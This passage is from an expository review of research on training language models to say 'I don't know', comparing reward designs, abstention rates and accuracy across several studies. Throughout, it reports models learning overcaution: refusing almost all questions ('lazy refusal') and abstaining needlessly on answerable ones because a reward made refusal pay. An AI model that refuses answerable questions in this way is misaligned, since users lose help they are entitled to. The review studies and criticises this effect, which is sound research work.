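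Early work used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked the model every training question and checked its answers against the answer key. They then trained it to give the correct answer to every question, followed by "I am sure" if its original answer had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. All the questions had an answer in the key, so the examples taught the model about its own mistakes.

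This behavior carried over to questions that nobody can answer. Before training, LLaMA-7B, an early open model, declined only 2% of Liu and colleagues' questions about invented subjects, even though the prompt allowed it to decline. After training, it expressed uncertainty about 99% of them. On the unanswerable part of SelfAware, the rate rose from 17% to 95%.

In a variant of the method, the researchers replaced the model's wrong answers with phrases such as "It is not known". OpenLLaMA-3B then abstained on 99.9% of the questions about invented subjects. But when they trained and tested it on MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions, it attempted only 6% of the questions in subjects it had trained on and 2% in other subjects. Abstaining lost little here, because the original model did no better than guessing.

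### Mixing damaged problems into mathematics training

Shi and colleagues built SUM, a set of mathematics problems altered to be unanswerable, to test how ordinary reinforcement training affects abstention and whether training on unanswerable problems can restore it. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and three models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on competition mathematics. Models earned 1 point for a correct answer or for saying "I don't know" to an unanswerable problem, and 0 for anything else, including abstaining on an answerable problem.

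They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method related to GRPO. PPO trains a second network to estimate the expected reward and compares each reply's reward with that estimate, whereas GRPO compares it with the rewards of a group of other replies. They also added a KL anchor with a small weight.

Ordinary training on only solvable problems reduced abstention in all four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate fell from 30% to 8% on UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems labelled by people. Shi and colleagues call this loss the "hallucination tax".

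They then repeated the training, replacing 10% of the solvable problems with SUM problems. Each pair of figures in the table compares ordinary training with the 10% mixture. The last column is the unweighted average of the results on five mathematics tests.

| Model | Abstentions on SUM test (%) | Abstentions on UMWP (%) | Abstentions on SelfAware (%) | Accuracy on solvable problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
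| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 73 | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 53 → 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 → 90 | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 53 → 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 1 | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 49 → 47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0 → 75 | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 34 → 32 |

Three of the models learned to abstain on most of the damaged problems and lost 2 to 4 points of accuracy on the solvable ones. Accuracy alone can't show whether they lost those points by answering wrongly or by abstaining needlessly. On a contest with just 40 problems, the small Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B dropped from 57% to 47%, although it had hardly learned to abstain. Some of the losses must therefore have a cause other than learning to abstain, such as chance or having fewer solvable problems to practise on.

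The share of damaged problems needed to teach abstention depended on the model. With 1%, none of the models learned much. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B needed 30%, where its average abstention rate on the three unanswerable tests jumped to about 90%. The two instruction-tuned models, which had already learned to follow requests, mostly learned to abstain within 50 training steps, while Qwen2.5-7B took 100 to 150.

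Larger shares of unanswerable training problems reduced accuracy on solvable problems more. When half of the training problems were unanswerable, Llama's abstention rate on the unanswerable tests reached 98%, but its accuracy on the solvable problems fell from 36% to 25%. It still kept about 70% of its correct answers, so it was using some cue to distinguish many solvable problems from unanswerable ones.

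The results on SelfAware are harder to interpret. Its questions are factual, such as where all aliens are located, and the models had trained only on mathematics. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge. But they used only SelfAware's unanswerable questions, and all of their answerable tests were mathematical. A model that had learned to decline everything outside mathematics could have abstained on 99% of those questions too. Testing the models on SelfAware's answerable questions would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

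### Rewarding the model for naming what is missing

A bare "I don't know" doesn't much help someone who left out a detail by accident, so Zhai, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, rewarded a model for identifying the missing information as well as for abstaining. In one of their examples, cos(arctan x) = x for some positive x, and the question asks for x² + y. The problem never defines y, so a good reply abstains and asks for its value. A reply that abstains because x is unknown identifies the wrong gap, since x can be worked out.

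They started with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and trained it in two stages. In the supervised warm-up, it imitated about 4,600 examples based on questions from AbstentionBench, with reasoning and replies written by the much larger DeepSeek-V3. Then came GRPO on SUM, with roughly 30% unanswerable problems, five replies per problem and a KL anchor. Each reply earned 1 point for following the required format, plus the following:

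| Reply | Answerable problem | Unanswerable problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | No such reply |
| Any other answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the gap correctly identified | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", without the right gap | −1 | 0.3 |

These rewards score needless abstention lower than a wrong answer. Suppose the model has no chance of answering correctly, but can identify what would be missing if the question were unanswerable. Abstaining then has a higher expected reward than guessing only if the question is more than 50% likely to be unanswerable. If the model can't identify what would be missing, the threshold rises to 77%. When a question certainly has an answer, as one about somebody's birthday does, the model should always guess, just as it should under right-or-wrong grading.

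Zhai and colleagues tested the model on about 2,900 questions, most from the same source datasets as the warm-up. They also trained versions that each lacked one component. The last column below is Youden's index, the abstention rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions (%) | Abstentions on answerable questions (%) | Abstentions on unanswerable questions (%) | Difference (points) |
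|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, before training | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | −9.4 |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 47.7 |
| No unanswerable training questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| No reinforcement stage | 55.4 | 17.3 | 51.9 | 34.6 |
| No supervised warm-up | 53.3 | 12.5 | 65.1 | 52.6 |
| No penalty for needless abstention | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 46.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, for comparison | 77.8 | 10.9 | 58.4 | 47.5 |

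Before training, the model abstained twice as often on answerable questions as on unanswerable ones. Afterwards, it could tell them apart about as well as DeepSeek-V3, though it had far less knowledge. When trained without unanswerable questions, the model almost never abstained.

Abstain-R1 got 57.2% of answerable questions right, compared with 67.5% for the version trained without unanswerable questions. Zhai and colleagues say that the training preserved performance on answerable questions, because accuracy rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, but comparing the two trained versions is fairer. Per 100 answerable questions, Abstain-R1 abstained on 20 more than the other version and got 10 fewer right. If the two did equally well on the rest, about half of the extra abstentions replaced a correct answer.

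The penalty for needless abstention mainly made the model answer more often. Without it, the model abstained more on both answerable and unanswerable questions and distinguished them almost as well. The version without a warm-up distinguished them better than the full model did, but it identified what was missing in only 8.5% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 55.1% for the full model. Removing the reward for identifying what was missing, while keeping the warm-up, lowered the full model's figure only to 50.2%. The model evidently learned to explain what was missing mostly by imitation during the warm-up.

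The model may also have had some of this ability before training. With five worked examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, the untrained model's abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose from 9% to 59%, while its needless abstentions rose from 19% to 23%. Supervised training on the problems from the reinforcement stage, again with reasoning by DeepSeek-V3, produced 78% abstention on unanswerable questions but only 47% accuracy on answerable ones.

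Abstain-R1 was much better at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones in mathematics, the subject of its reinforcement stage, than in general world knowledge. In mathematics, it abstained on 69% of the unanswerable questions and 0.4% of the answerable ones, and its accuracy rose from 47% to 71%. On general world knowledge, the abstention rates were 59% and 39% respectively, and accuracy fell from 42.5% to 37%. So outside mathematics, some of the model's apparent skill at abstaining is a greater readiness to decline any question.

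For SelfAware, Zhai and colleagues again report results only for the unanswerable questions. The untrained model already abstained on 82% of these, which left little room for improvement, and after training it abstained on 91%. On Abstain-QA, a multiple-choice test, abstentions rose from 30% to 40% on the unanswerable questions and from 15% to 17% on the answerable ones.

### Search agents that stop searching

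An unanswerable mathematics problem usually contains the evidence that something is missing, but a search agent (a model that sends queries to a search tool and reads the results) has to search to find out whether an answer is available. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about how many miles of highway there are in the city where a Ming emperor greeted a guest. The agent works out that the city is Nanjing, but the passages it finds give only the road density, so it replies "not enough information".

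Zhang and colleagues built their agents on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained them with GRPO on 5,000 questions that each take several Wikipedia searches to answer. They sampled 16 replies per question and used no KL penalty. Some agents started reinforcement training directly, which the researchers call training "from scratch", although the model had already learned to follow instructions. Others first had supervised training on 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model.

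In one set of runs, the researchers mixed unanswerable questions into the training data. A correct answer or a correct abstention scored 1, and anything else scored 0. They then tested the agents on ordinary questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Precision is the share of attempted questions that the agent answered correctly.

| Unanswerable share of training questions | From scratch: abstentions | From scratch: accuracy | From scratch: precision | After warm-up: abstentions | After warm-up: accuracy | After warm-up: precision |
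|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 47.2% | 47.4% | 0.2% | 54.4% | 54.5% |
| 10% | 6.0% | 48.3% | 51.0% | 0.1% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| 20% | 29.3% | 42.5% | 57.8% | 0.4% | 55.1% | 55.3% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 30.5% | 58.8% | 1.8% | 55.7% | 56.7% |

When an agent was trained from scratch, making 10% of the training questions unanswerable did no harm and may have helped a little. At 30%, the agent declined more than half of the test questions and its accuracy fell by a third. Compared with the agent trained without unanswerable questions, it abstained on 52 more questions in every 100 and got 17 fewer right. Most of the extra abstentions therefore replaced wrong answers, but about a third replaced correct ones. The harm was greatest on MuSiQue, the hardest collection, where the agent declined 75% of the questions and its accuracy fell from 27% to 9%.

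After the warm-up, the same unanswerable questions had almost no visible effect. Zhang and colleagues call this stubborn overconfidence and say the agents ignored the unanswerable questions. Their figures don't establish that, because every test question had an answer, and an agent that had learned to abstain only on unanswerable questions would also have answered nearly all of the test questions. A test that included unanswerable questions could show whether the agents had learned to abstain on them.

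The researchers also tried teaching abstention by imitation alone. They replaced 10% to 30% of the warm-up examples with searches that ended in an abstention. The agents then declined 11% to 13% of the test questions, whatever the share, and precision rose from 53% to between 57% and 60%.

### A small reward for abstaining anywhere

In another set of runs, which used no unanswerable questions, the agent earned a fixed reward for abstaining on any question. When trained from scratch with a reward of 0.05 or 0.1, the agent abstained on 99.9% of the test questions and answered none correctly. At 0.2, it still attempted 8% of the questions but got none right.

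The scoring doesn't explain this collapse. If abstaining earns 0.05 and a correct answer earns 1, a model should abstain only when it is less than 5% likely to be right, but the agent got 49% of the questions right without a reward for abstaining. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it drifted into "lazy refusal" because abstaining takes a few words, while a correct answer takes a series of successful searches.

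After the warm-up, fixed rewards didn't cause a collapse. With a reward of 0.2, the model abstained on 24% of the questions, precision rose to 65%, and accuracy fell from 55% to 49%. With a reward of 0.6, it abstained on 42%, precision rose to 75%, and accuracy fell to 44%.

### A reward that depends on earlier success

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, AWA-RL, gives each question its own reward for abstaining. They first measure how often an agent trained without abstention gets the question right, and count anything below 5% as 5%. They then calculate:

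adjusted success = (earlier success)^γ

base reward for abstaining = 1 − adjusted success

The exponent γ, between 0 and 1, is the "courage" factor. A smaller γ makes the adjusted success larger, which lowers the reward for abstaining:

| Earlier success on the question | Base reward with γ = 1 | Base reward with γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.10 |
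| 90% | 0.10 | 0.02 |

If the earlier agent got a question right 30% of the time and the new agent does equally well, answering earns 0.30 on average. Abstaining earns 0.70 with γ = 1, which makes it the better choice, but only 0.21 with γ = 0.2, so the agent should answer. The confidence threshold, where answering and abstaining earn the same, is 50% with γ = 1 and about 25% with γ = 0.2.

A second step corrects the reward if the agents abstain too often or too rarely. The expected abstention rate for a batch of questions is the average of their base rewards. If the actual rate is higher, the program deducts:

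(actual rate − expected rate) ÷ (1 − expected rate) × (1 + base reward)

If the actual rate is lower, it adds:

(expected rate − actual rate) ÷ expected rate × (1 − base reward)

If the expected rate is 20% but the agent has been abstaining 40% of the time, the deduction for the 30% question with γ = 0.2 is 0.20 ÷ 0.80 × 1.21, or 0.30. The reward for abstaining drops from 0.21 to −0.09, which is less than the 0 for a wrong answer. If the agent has instead been abstaining only 10% of the time, the program adds 0.10 ÷ 0.20 × 0.79, or 0.39, and abstaining earns about 0.61. The program averages the rate over recent batches and adjusts it in steps, so one unusual batch doesn't change the rewards much.

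The correction has to take effect early, because GRPO has no better outcome to reinforce once an agent abstains in all 16 attempts at a question. AWA-RL kept agents trained from scratch out of that state. With γ = 0.2, the agent abstained on 25% of the questions and got 46% right, whereas with the fixed rewards it had got none right. But with γ = 1, accuracy was only 32%, and precision was slightly lower than without any reward for abstaining.

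### How much the remedy gains

Zhang and colleagues compare the agents by a measure they call reliability-aware F1, or RA-F1. It is the harmonic mean of precision and accuracy:

RA-F1 = 2 × precision × accuracy ÷ (precision + accuracy)

An agent that refuses every question scores zero on RA-F1, because it gives no correct answers. Like any single score, RA-F1 also implies a confidence threshold for answering. The formula simplifies to twice the number of correct answers, divided by the total number of questions plus the number attempted. One more attempt therefore raises the score if its chance of being right exceeds half the current RA-F1. At the best score in the study, that threshold is about 29%, so the measure favours agents that are fairly willing to guess.

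The table shows results after the warm-up. The last column is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is equivalent to an error penalty of 1.

| Reward for abstaining | Abstentions | Accuracy | Precision | RA-F1 | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 55.2% | 55.9% | 55.6% | 11.6 |
| Fixed, 0.2 | 23.9% | 48.8% | 64.9% | 55.3% | 21.5 |
| Fixed, 0.6 | 42.1% | 43.8% | 75.0% | 55.0% | 29.7 |
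| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 19.2% | 52.9% | 66.2% | 58.5% | 25.0 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.25 | 22.5% | 50.9% | 66.4% | 57.3% | 24.3 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 38.3% | 45.8% | 73.8% | 56.1% | 29.9 |

The best setting by RA-F1 is γ = 0.2, which raised precision from 55.9% to 66.2% and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. With an error penalty of 1, γ = 1 would score highest, just above a fixed reward of 0.6.

In a closer comparison, between agents that abstained about equally often, AWA-RL with γ = 0.25 beat the fixed reward of 0.2 by 2.1 points in accuracy and 1.5 in precision. These gaps may be partly due to chance, because two runs trained from scratch without unanswerable questions, and with apparently equivalent rewards, also differed by 2.1 points in accuracy. AWA-RL's clearest advantage is that it prevented the collapse in training from scratch.

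Its abstentions didn't simply follow difficulty either. With γ = 0.2, the agent declined 34% of the questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA but only 14% of those from MuSiQue, which was much harder for it. Nearly all the loss in accuracy came from 2WikiMultiHopQA. On HotpotQA, which wasn't in the training data, accuracy rose slightly and precision increased from 68% to 76%.

AWA-RL works without unanswerable questions. Like R-Tuning, it relies on a record of what a particular model gets right, so a trainer has to run the model on every question first. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a model that knows less about minority cultures or less widely used languages would learn to decline questions about them more often.

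### Why the results differ

Shi et al. and Zhang et al. both trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on data that included unanswerable questions. In mathematics, the model's accuracy on solvable problems stayed between 50% and 53% even when half of the training problems were unanswerable. When trained from scratch as a search agent, it lost a third of its accuracy when 30% of the training questions were unanswerable. Neither the starting model nor the share of unanswerable questions can explain that difference alone.

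The difference in tasks is a plausible explanation, though nobody has isolated its effect. A careful reader can often see that a damaged mathematics problem is missing a number. A search agent that finds nothing has difficulty telling whether the question is unanswerable or it searched badly. If it can't tell, a 30% share of unanswerable questions is close to the point at which a model with 47% accuracy does better by refusing everything. The training methods also differed, since Shi and colleagues used PPO with a KL anchor and Zhang and colleagues used GRPO without one.

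How often a model abstains before reinforcement training probably matters too. Zhai and colleagues' warm-up included abstentions, and their model abstained on 52% of unanswerable questions before the reinforcement stage and 68% after it. Zhang and colleagues' warm-up contained only successful searches, and afterwards their agent declined none of the test questions. GRPO can't reinforce abstention if none of the replies abstain, which may be why the unanswerable questions had so little visible effect. But the agent must have abstained occasionally during training, because a fixed reward of 0.2 was enough to make it abstain more often.

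Penalties for needless abstentions may explain some of the rest. The model that Zhai and colleagues trained without a warm-up also saw about 30% unanswerable questions, but it declined only 12.5% of the answerable ones. It lost a point for each needless abstention, while Zhang and colleagues' agents lost nothing. The two experiments used models of different sizes and different tasks, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the penalty. Within Zhai and colleagues' experiment, however, removing the penalty raised needless abstentions from 20% to 36%.

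## Which rewards have kept models answering?

Several teams have trained models on questions with known answers and rewarded "I don't know" more than a wrong answer. This is meant to directly encourage models to admit when they don't know a fact such as a real person's birthday, which training on unanswerable questions doesn't do. Another design has the model answer every time and state how confident it is.

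### Three rewards instead of two

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a ternary reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. It trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions that each come with up to 50 web pages, using GRPO with a weak KL penalty. The prompt told models to reply "invalid question" to any question with a false premise, so "I don't know" was never the best possible reply.

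Under GRPO, this reward encourages or discourages abstention depending on how the other replies to the same question turn out. The table shows the arithmetic for groups of eight replies, two of which abstain:

| The other six replies | Average reward | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of abstaining | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 wrong | −0.75 | no such reply | +1.73 | −0.58 |
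| 1 right, 5 wrong | −0.5 | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| 3 right, 3 wrong | 0 | +1.15 | 0 | −1.15 |
| 5 right, 1 wrong | +0.5 | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |

Abstaining becomes more likely when wrong answers outnumber right ones, and less likely when right answers are in the majority. So as the model gets better at a question, training stops encouraging it to abstain and starts encouraging it to answer. If abstentions also earned −1, as in ordinary right-or-wrong training, the model would learn nothing from the group in the first row, and the other groups would discourage abstentions as strongly as wrong answers.

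The results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on CRAG show the difference. R-Tuning is the imitation method that trains a model to abstain on questions it got wrong. All figures are percentages of the questions.

| Training | With web pages: right | Wrong | Abstained | Without web pages: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 40.1 | 44.5 | 15.4 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 42.8 | 57.2 | 0 |
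| R-Tuning | 48.4 | 33.1 | 18.5 | 25.8 | 39.5 | 34.7 |
| Ternary reward | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 38.7 | 16.3 | 45.0 |

Wei and colleagues didn't count over-abstentions, but comparing the two rewards gives an estimate. With web pages, the ternary reward produced about 24 more abstentions and 4 fewer right answers per 100 questions. That means roughly one in six of the extra abstentions replaced a right answer. Without web pages, about one in eleven did.

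The model declined far more on harder questions. On MuSiQue, which requires several steps of reasoning, Llama abstained on 69% of the questions even when given Wikipedia passages. Its accuracy was 15%, compared with 26% under the right-or-wrong reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, working without passages, declined 91% of the questions. It got 3.6% right and 5.3% wrong, so it would have scored slightly better by declining the rest too.

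The model trained with the ternary reward was not as cautious on school mathematics, where it had less need to abstain. It declined only 2.7% of the problems in the GSM8K benchmark and got 85% right. The R-Tuning model, also trained on CRAG, declined 91% of the same problems, although the untrained model got 83% of them right.

### When the marking program misses right answers

The same ternary reward did cause a collapse when Wei and colleagues graded the training answers with a simple rule-based program instead of their usual language model judge. The trained model declined 96% of the test questions and got none right.

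One of their examples, which asks how many times the singer Lizzo has won the Grammy for Album of the Year, suggests why. The answer key reads "has never won". A model answered "0", which the judge accepted, but a program that looks for matching words would mark it wrong. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, but the program recognises only two thirds of its correct answers. Its apparent accuracy drops to 40%, so answering loses 0.2 points on average, while abstaining loses nothing. A program can recognise "I don't know" much more easily than most correct answers, so crude marking favours refusal.

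Changing the reward for abstaining had a milder effect. As the reward rose from −0.5 to 0 to 0.5 points, the share of CRAG questions that Llama declined rose from 15% to 24% to 34%, and its accuracy fell from 58% to 57% to 51%.

The researchers also tried basing the reward on whether the model could already answer the question. Before training, they sampled 256 answers to each training question. If none was right, they gave 1 point for abstaining and −1 for anything else. Combined with the ternary reward, this increased wrong answers from 19% to 22% and slightly lowered accuracy. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the fixed labels, which become outdated as the model learns. Zhang, Fan and colleagues' AWA-RL also relies on earlier success, but it corrects its rewards during training.

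### A separate model for each penalty

The ternary reward's 50% threshold is too low for some uses. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li kept 0 points for an abstention and trained a separate model for each of several error penalties. One of their experiments used Qwen3.5-4B and the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems:

| Error penalty λ | Confidence threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy of the λ = 0 model on the declined problems |
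|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 34% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 41% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 55% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 75% |

The last column is a direct check for over-abstention. It shows how well the model trained without a penalty did on the problems that each model declined in at least half of its 16 attempts. With a penalty of 1, the declined problems were much harder than average, since the unpenalised model solved only 34% of them, compared with 88.5% overall. With a penalty of 10, the unpenalised model solved three quarters of the declined problems. Declining those problems makes sense if one mistake cancels out ten right answers, but a student who could tolerate a few mistakes would lose a lot of help.

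The researchers used the same validation problems to choose which stage of each training run to report and to measure its results, so the figures may slightly overstate performance.

A medical experiment tested a weaker model, Qwen3-1.7B, on multiple-choice questions from MedMCQA, which depend more on knowledge. The model got 50% right when it answered everything. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, it attempted 54% of the questions and got 59% of those right. With a penalty of 5, it attempted only 7% and got 87% of those right. With a penalty of 10, it declined 99.6%. None of the medical models reached the 91% accuracy needed for answering to be worthwhile at that penalty, so near-total refusal was a reasonable response to the reward.

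Mohamadi and colleagues also tried replacing the five separately trained models with a single model trained with different penalties stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate on MATH rose by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the five models.

### Passing a declined question on

The researchers also put the separate models to use together. In what they call a cascade, the most cautious model gets the question first. If it abstains, the question goes to the next most cautious, and so on until one answers. On MATH, this produced the following results:

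| Models used, by training penalty | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 1 |
| 10, then 5 | 82.6% | 5.4% | 12.0% | 1.34 |
| 10, 5, 2, then 1 | 88.5% | 6.9% | 4.6% | 1.53 |
| 10, 5, 2, 1, then 0 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 1.58 |

The full cascade answered 1.5 percentage points more questions correctly than the unpenalised model alone. Taking the most common of 16 answers from the unpenalised model did slightly better than the cascade, at 91%, but needed about ten times as many queries.

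The four-model cascade did only slightly better than a single cautious model. It got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, while the model trained with a penalty of 1 got 87.6% right and 6.3% wrong on its own. That hardly justifies training and running three more models. But the cascade does let users judge roughly how reliable an answer is by which model gave it. Answers from the most cautious model were right almost 96% of the time.

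Mohamadi and colleagues also tried asking the same model again after it abstained, using logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. A Qwen3-1.7B model trained with a penalty of 1 got 77.5% of the puzzles right in one attempt. With up to 64 attempts, it got 92.5% right, and abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. But some of those abstentions became wrong or unusable replies, which rose from about 3% to 7%.

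### How far the reward for abstaining can go

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for abstaining instead of the error penalty. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. If abstaining earns r, the confidence threshold is (1 + r) ÷ 2. They trained Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Qwen-3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on about 8,000 questions and tested them on about 100. The MedMCQA results were:

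| Reward for abstaining | Confidence threshold | Granite: right | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% | 51% | 0% | 61% | 39% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% | 46% | 7% | 60% | 33% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% | 6% | 78% | 56% | 27% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48% | 10% | 41% |

With so few test questions, differences of several points could be due to chance. The jump in Granite's abstentions from 7% to 78% is much too large to be chance, and the model's starting accuracy helps explain it. Before training, Granite got 47% of questions right and 53% wrong when it could not abstain. Answering everything would therefore lose about 0.06 points per question, so refusing everything scores better whenever the reward for abstaining is above −0.06.

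Without the option to abstain, Qwen answered 67.5% of questions correctly, which is worth an average of 0.35 points per question. That is still more than the highest reward for abstaining that Jha and colleagues tried. They suggest that the larger model was better calibrated, but the difference in accuracy could explain much of why it was less prone to refusing.

Granite didn't learn to abstain on Hendrycks Math (another name for the MATH collection). It had abstained on only 0.03% of the problems before training, so its groups of eight replies almost never included an abstention to reinforce. With a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, it ended up getting 66% of the problems right and 34% wrong, and it never abstained.

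To get around this, the researchers first trained Granite on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement training with −0.5 points for abstaining, it got 35% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. They describe this as halving the untrained model's errors while losing about 10 points of accuracy. Comparing it with the version that skipped this warm-up is more revealing, because it gave 31 fewer right answers per 100 problems than that version and only 8 fewer wrong ones. Teaching a model to abstain on random questions evidently also makes its answers worse.

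Using R-Tuning for the warm-up worked no better, and about 60% of the replies afterwards were abstentions. When the researchers then set the reward for abstaining to 0, Granite declined to answer 96% of the problems.

### Rewarding an honest confidence estimate

Damani, Puri and colleagues took a different approach in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). In their method, RLCR, the model always gives an answer and states how likely it is to be right. Wei and colleagues give the reward as:

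reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts, and a lower score is better.

Suppose a model gives a date for a birthday and states 80% confidence. If the date is right, the Brier score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the reward is 0.96. If it is wrong, the Brier score is 0.8² = 0.64 and the reward is −0.64. The average reward depends on how often such answers are right. If the true figure is 60%, the possible statements compare as follows:

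| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.35 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

The honest statement, 60%, gets the highest average reward. In general, if an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence c, the average reward is 2pc − c², which reaches its maximum of p² when c equals p. A model therefore gets more reward by finding more reliable answers and by stating its confidence in them honestly. The correctness term stops it from getting full marks by giving wrong answers with 0% confidence.

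This reward can't teach blanket refusal, because the model doesn't have the option to abstain. A program can add that option later by hiding answers below a threshold, as in Moon's tests. *Honesty over Accuracy* includes a test of this with an RLCR-style version of Qwen3.5-4B on MATH:

| Error penalty | Confidence threshold | Right | Wrong | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.7% | 11.3% | 0% |
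| 1 | 50% | 87.3% | 7.4% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 80.9% | 5.8% | 13.2% |
| 5 | 83% | 80.9% | 5.8% | 13.3% |
| 10 | 91% | 42.7% | 2.6% | 54.7% |

At a threshold of 50%, this was nearly as good as training a model with a penalty of 1. At 91%, it hid more than half of the answers, while the separately trained model abstained on 34% and got 20 points more right.

Over-abstention is easy to count here because the hidden answers still exist. Raising the threshold from 83% to 91% hid another 41 answers per 100, of which 38 were right. Their accuracy of 92% was just above the threshold, so the program should have shown them. The model's stated confidence was slightly too low, and even a small error like this can hide many correct answers when many fall just below the threshold.

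Calibration may also fail to carry over to other subjects. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a reward based only on the Brier score. They fixed the answers in advance so the model couldn't earn points by answering badly on purpose. On factual questions like those used in training, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 42 to 16 percentage points. On the math problems in GSM8K, the gap stayed at about 33 points, although the model got better at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones. A program could still use such estimates, but someone would have to set a new confidence threshold for mathematics.

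Jenane and colleagues got better results with a different training target. They sampled several answers to each question, measured how much the answers differed in meaning, and converted that difference into a probability of error. Training the model to state this probability reduced the gap to 7 points on factual questions and 3 on GSM8K.

### Would refusing everything have scored better?

A model's willingness to keep answering is impressive only if the reward gave it an incentive to stop. The table below compares the scores of three policies under each reward, in points per 100 questions. The figures for answering everything come from a version of the model without a reward for abstaining, so they only estimate what the model could have scored that way during training.

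| Training and test | Answering everything | Refusing everything | Trained model | Abstentions | Did the researchers check for over-abstention? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL, Llama, CRAG with web pages | 21 | 0 | 37 | 24% | Not directly |
| The same without web pages | −14 | 0 | 22 | 45% | Not directly |
| The same with web pages and 0.5 for abstaining | 21 | 50 | 52 | 34% | Not directly |
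| Honesty over Accuracy, MATH, penalty of 1 | 77 | 0 | 81 | 6% | Yes |
| The same with a penalty of 10 | −26 | 0 | 35 | 34% | Yes |
| Honesty over Accuracy, MedMCQA, penalty of 5 | −199 | 0 | 2 | 93% | Yes |
| Honesty over Accuracy, logic puzzles, penalty of 20 | −236 | 0 | 0 | 100% | In examples |
| Jha and colleagues, Granite, MedMCQA, 0 for abstaining | −6 | 0 | 9 | 78% | No |
| The same with 0.3 for abstaining | −6 | 30 | 30 | 100% | No |
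| Jha and colleagues, Qwen, MedMCQA, 0.3 for abstaining | 35 | 30 | 50 | 41% | No |
| RLCR-style model, MATH, scored with a penalty of 10 | −24 | 0 | 17 | 55% | Can be counted |

In the first, fourth and tenth rows, answering everything beat refusing everything, so those successes don't contradict the collapses in other experiments. But Llama without web pages and the MATH model with a penalty of 10 show that a reward favouring blanket refusal over constant answering doesn't always lead to collapse. Both would have done better by refusing everything than by answering everything, yet they learned to answer selectively and did better still.

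Granite's complete refusal was close to the best it could do. When abstaining earned no points, it attempted about 21 of every 100 questions and got 15 of them right. Giving the same answers when abstaining earned 0.3 points would have scored only 2 or 3 points more per 100 questions than refusing everything.

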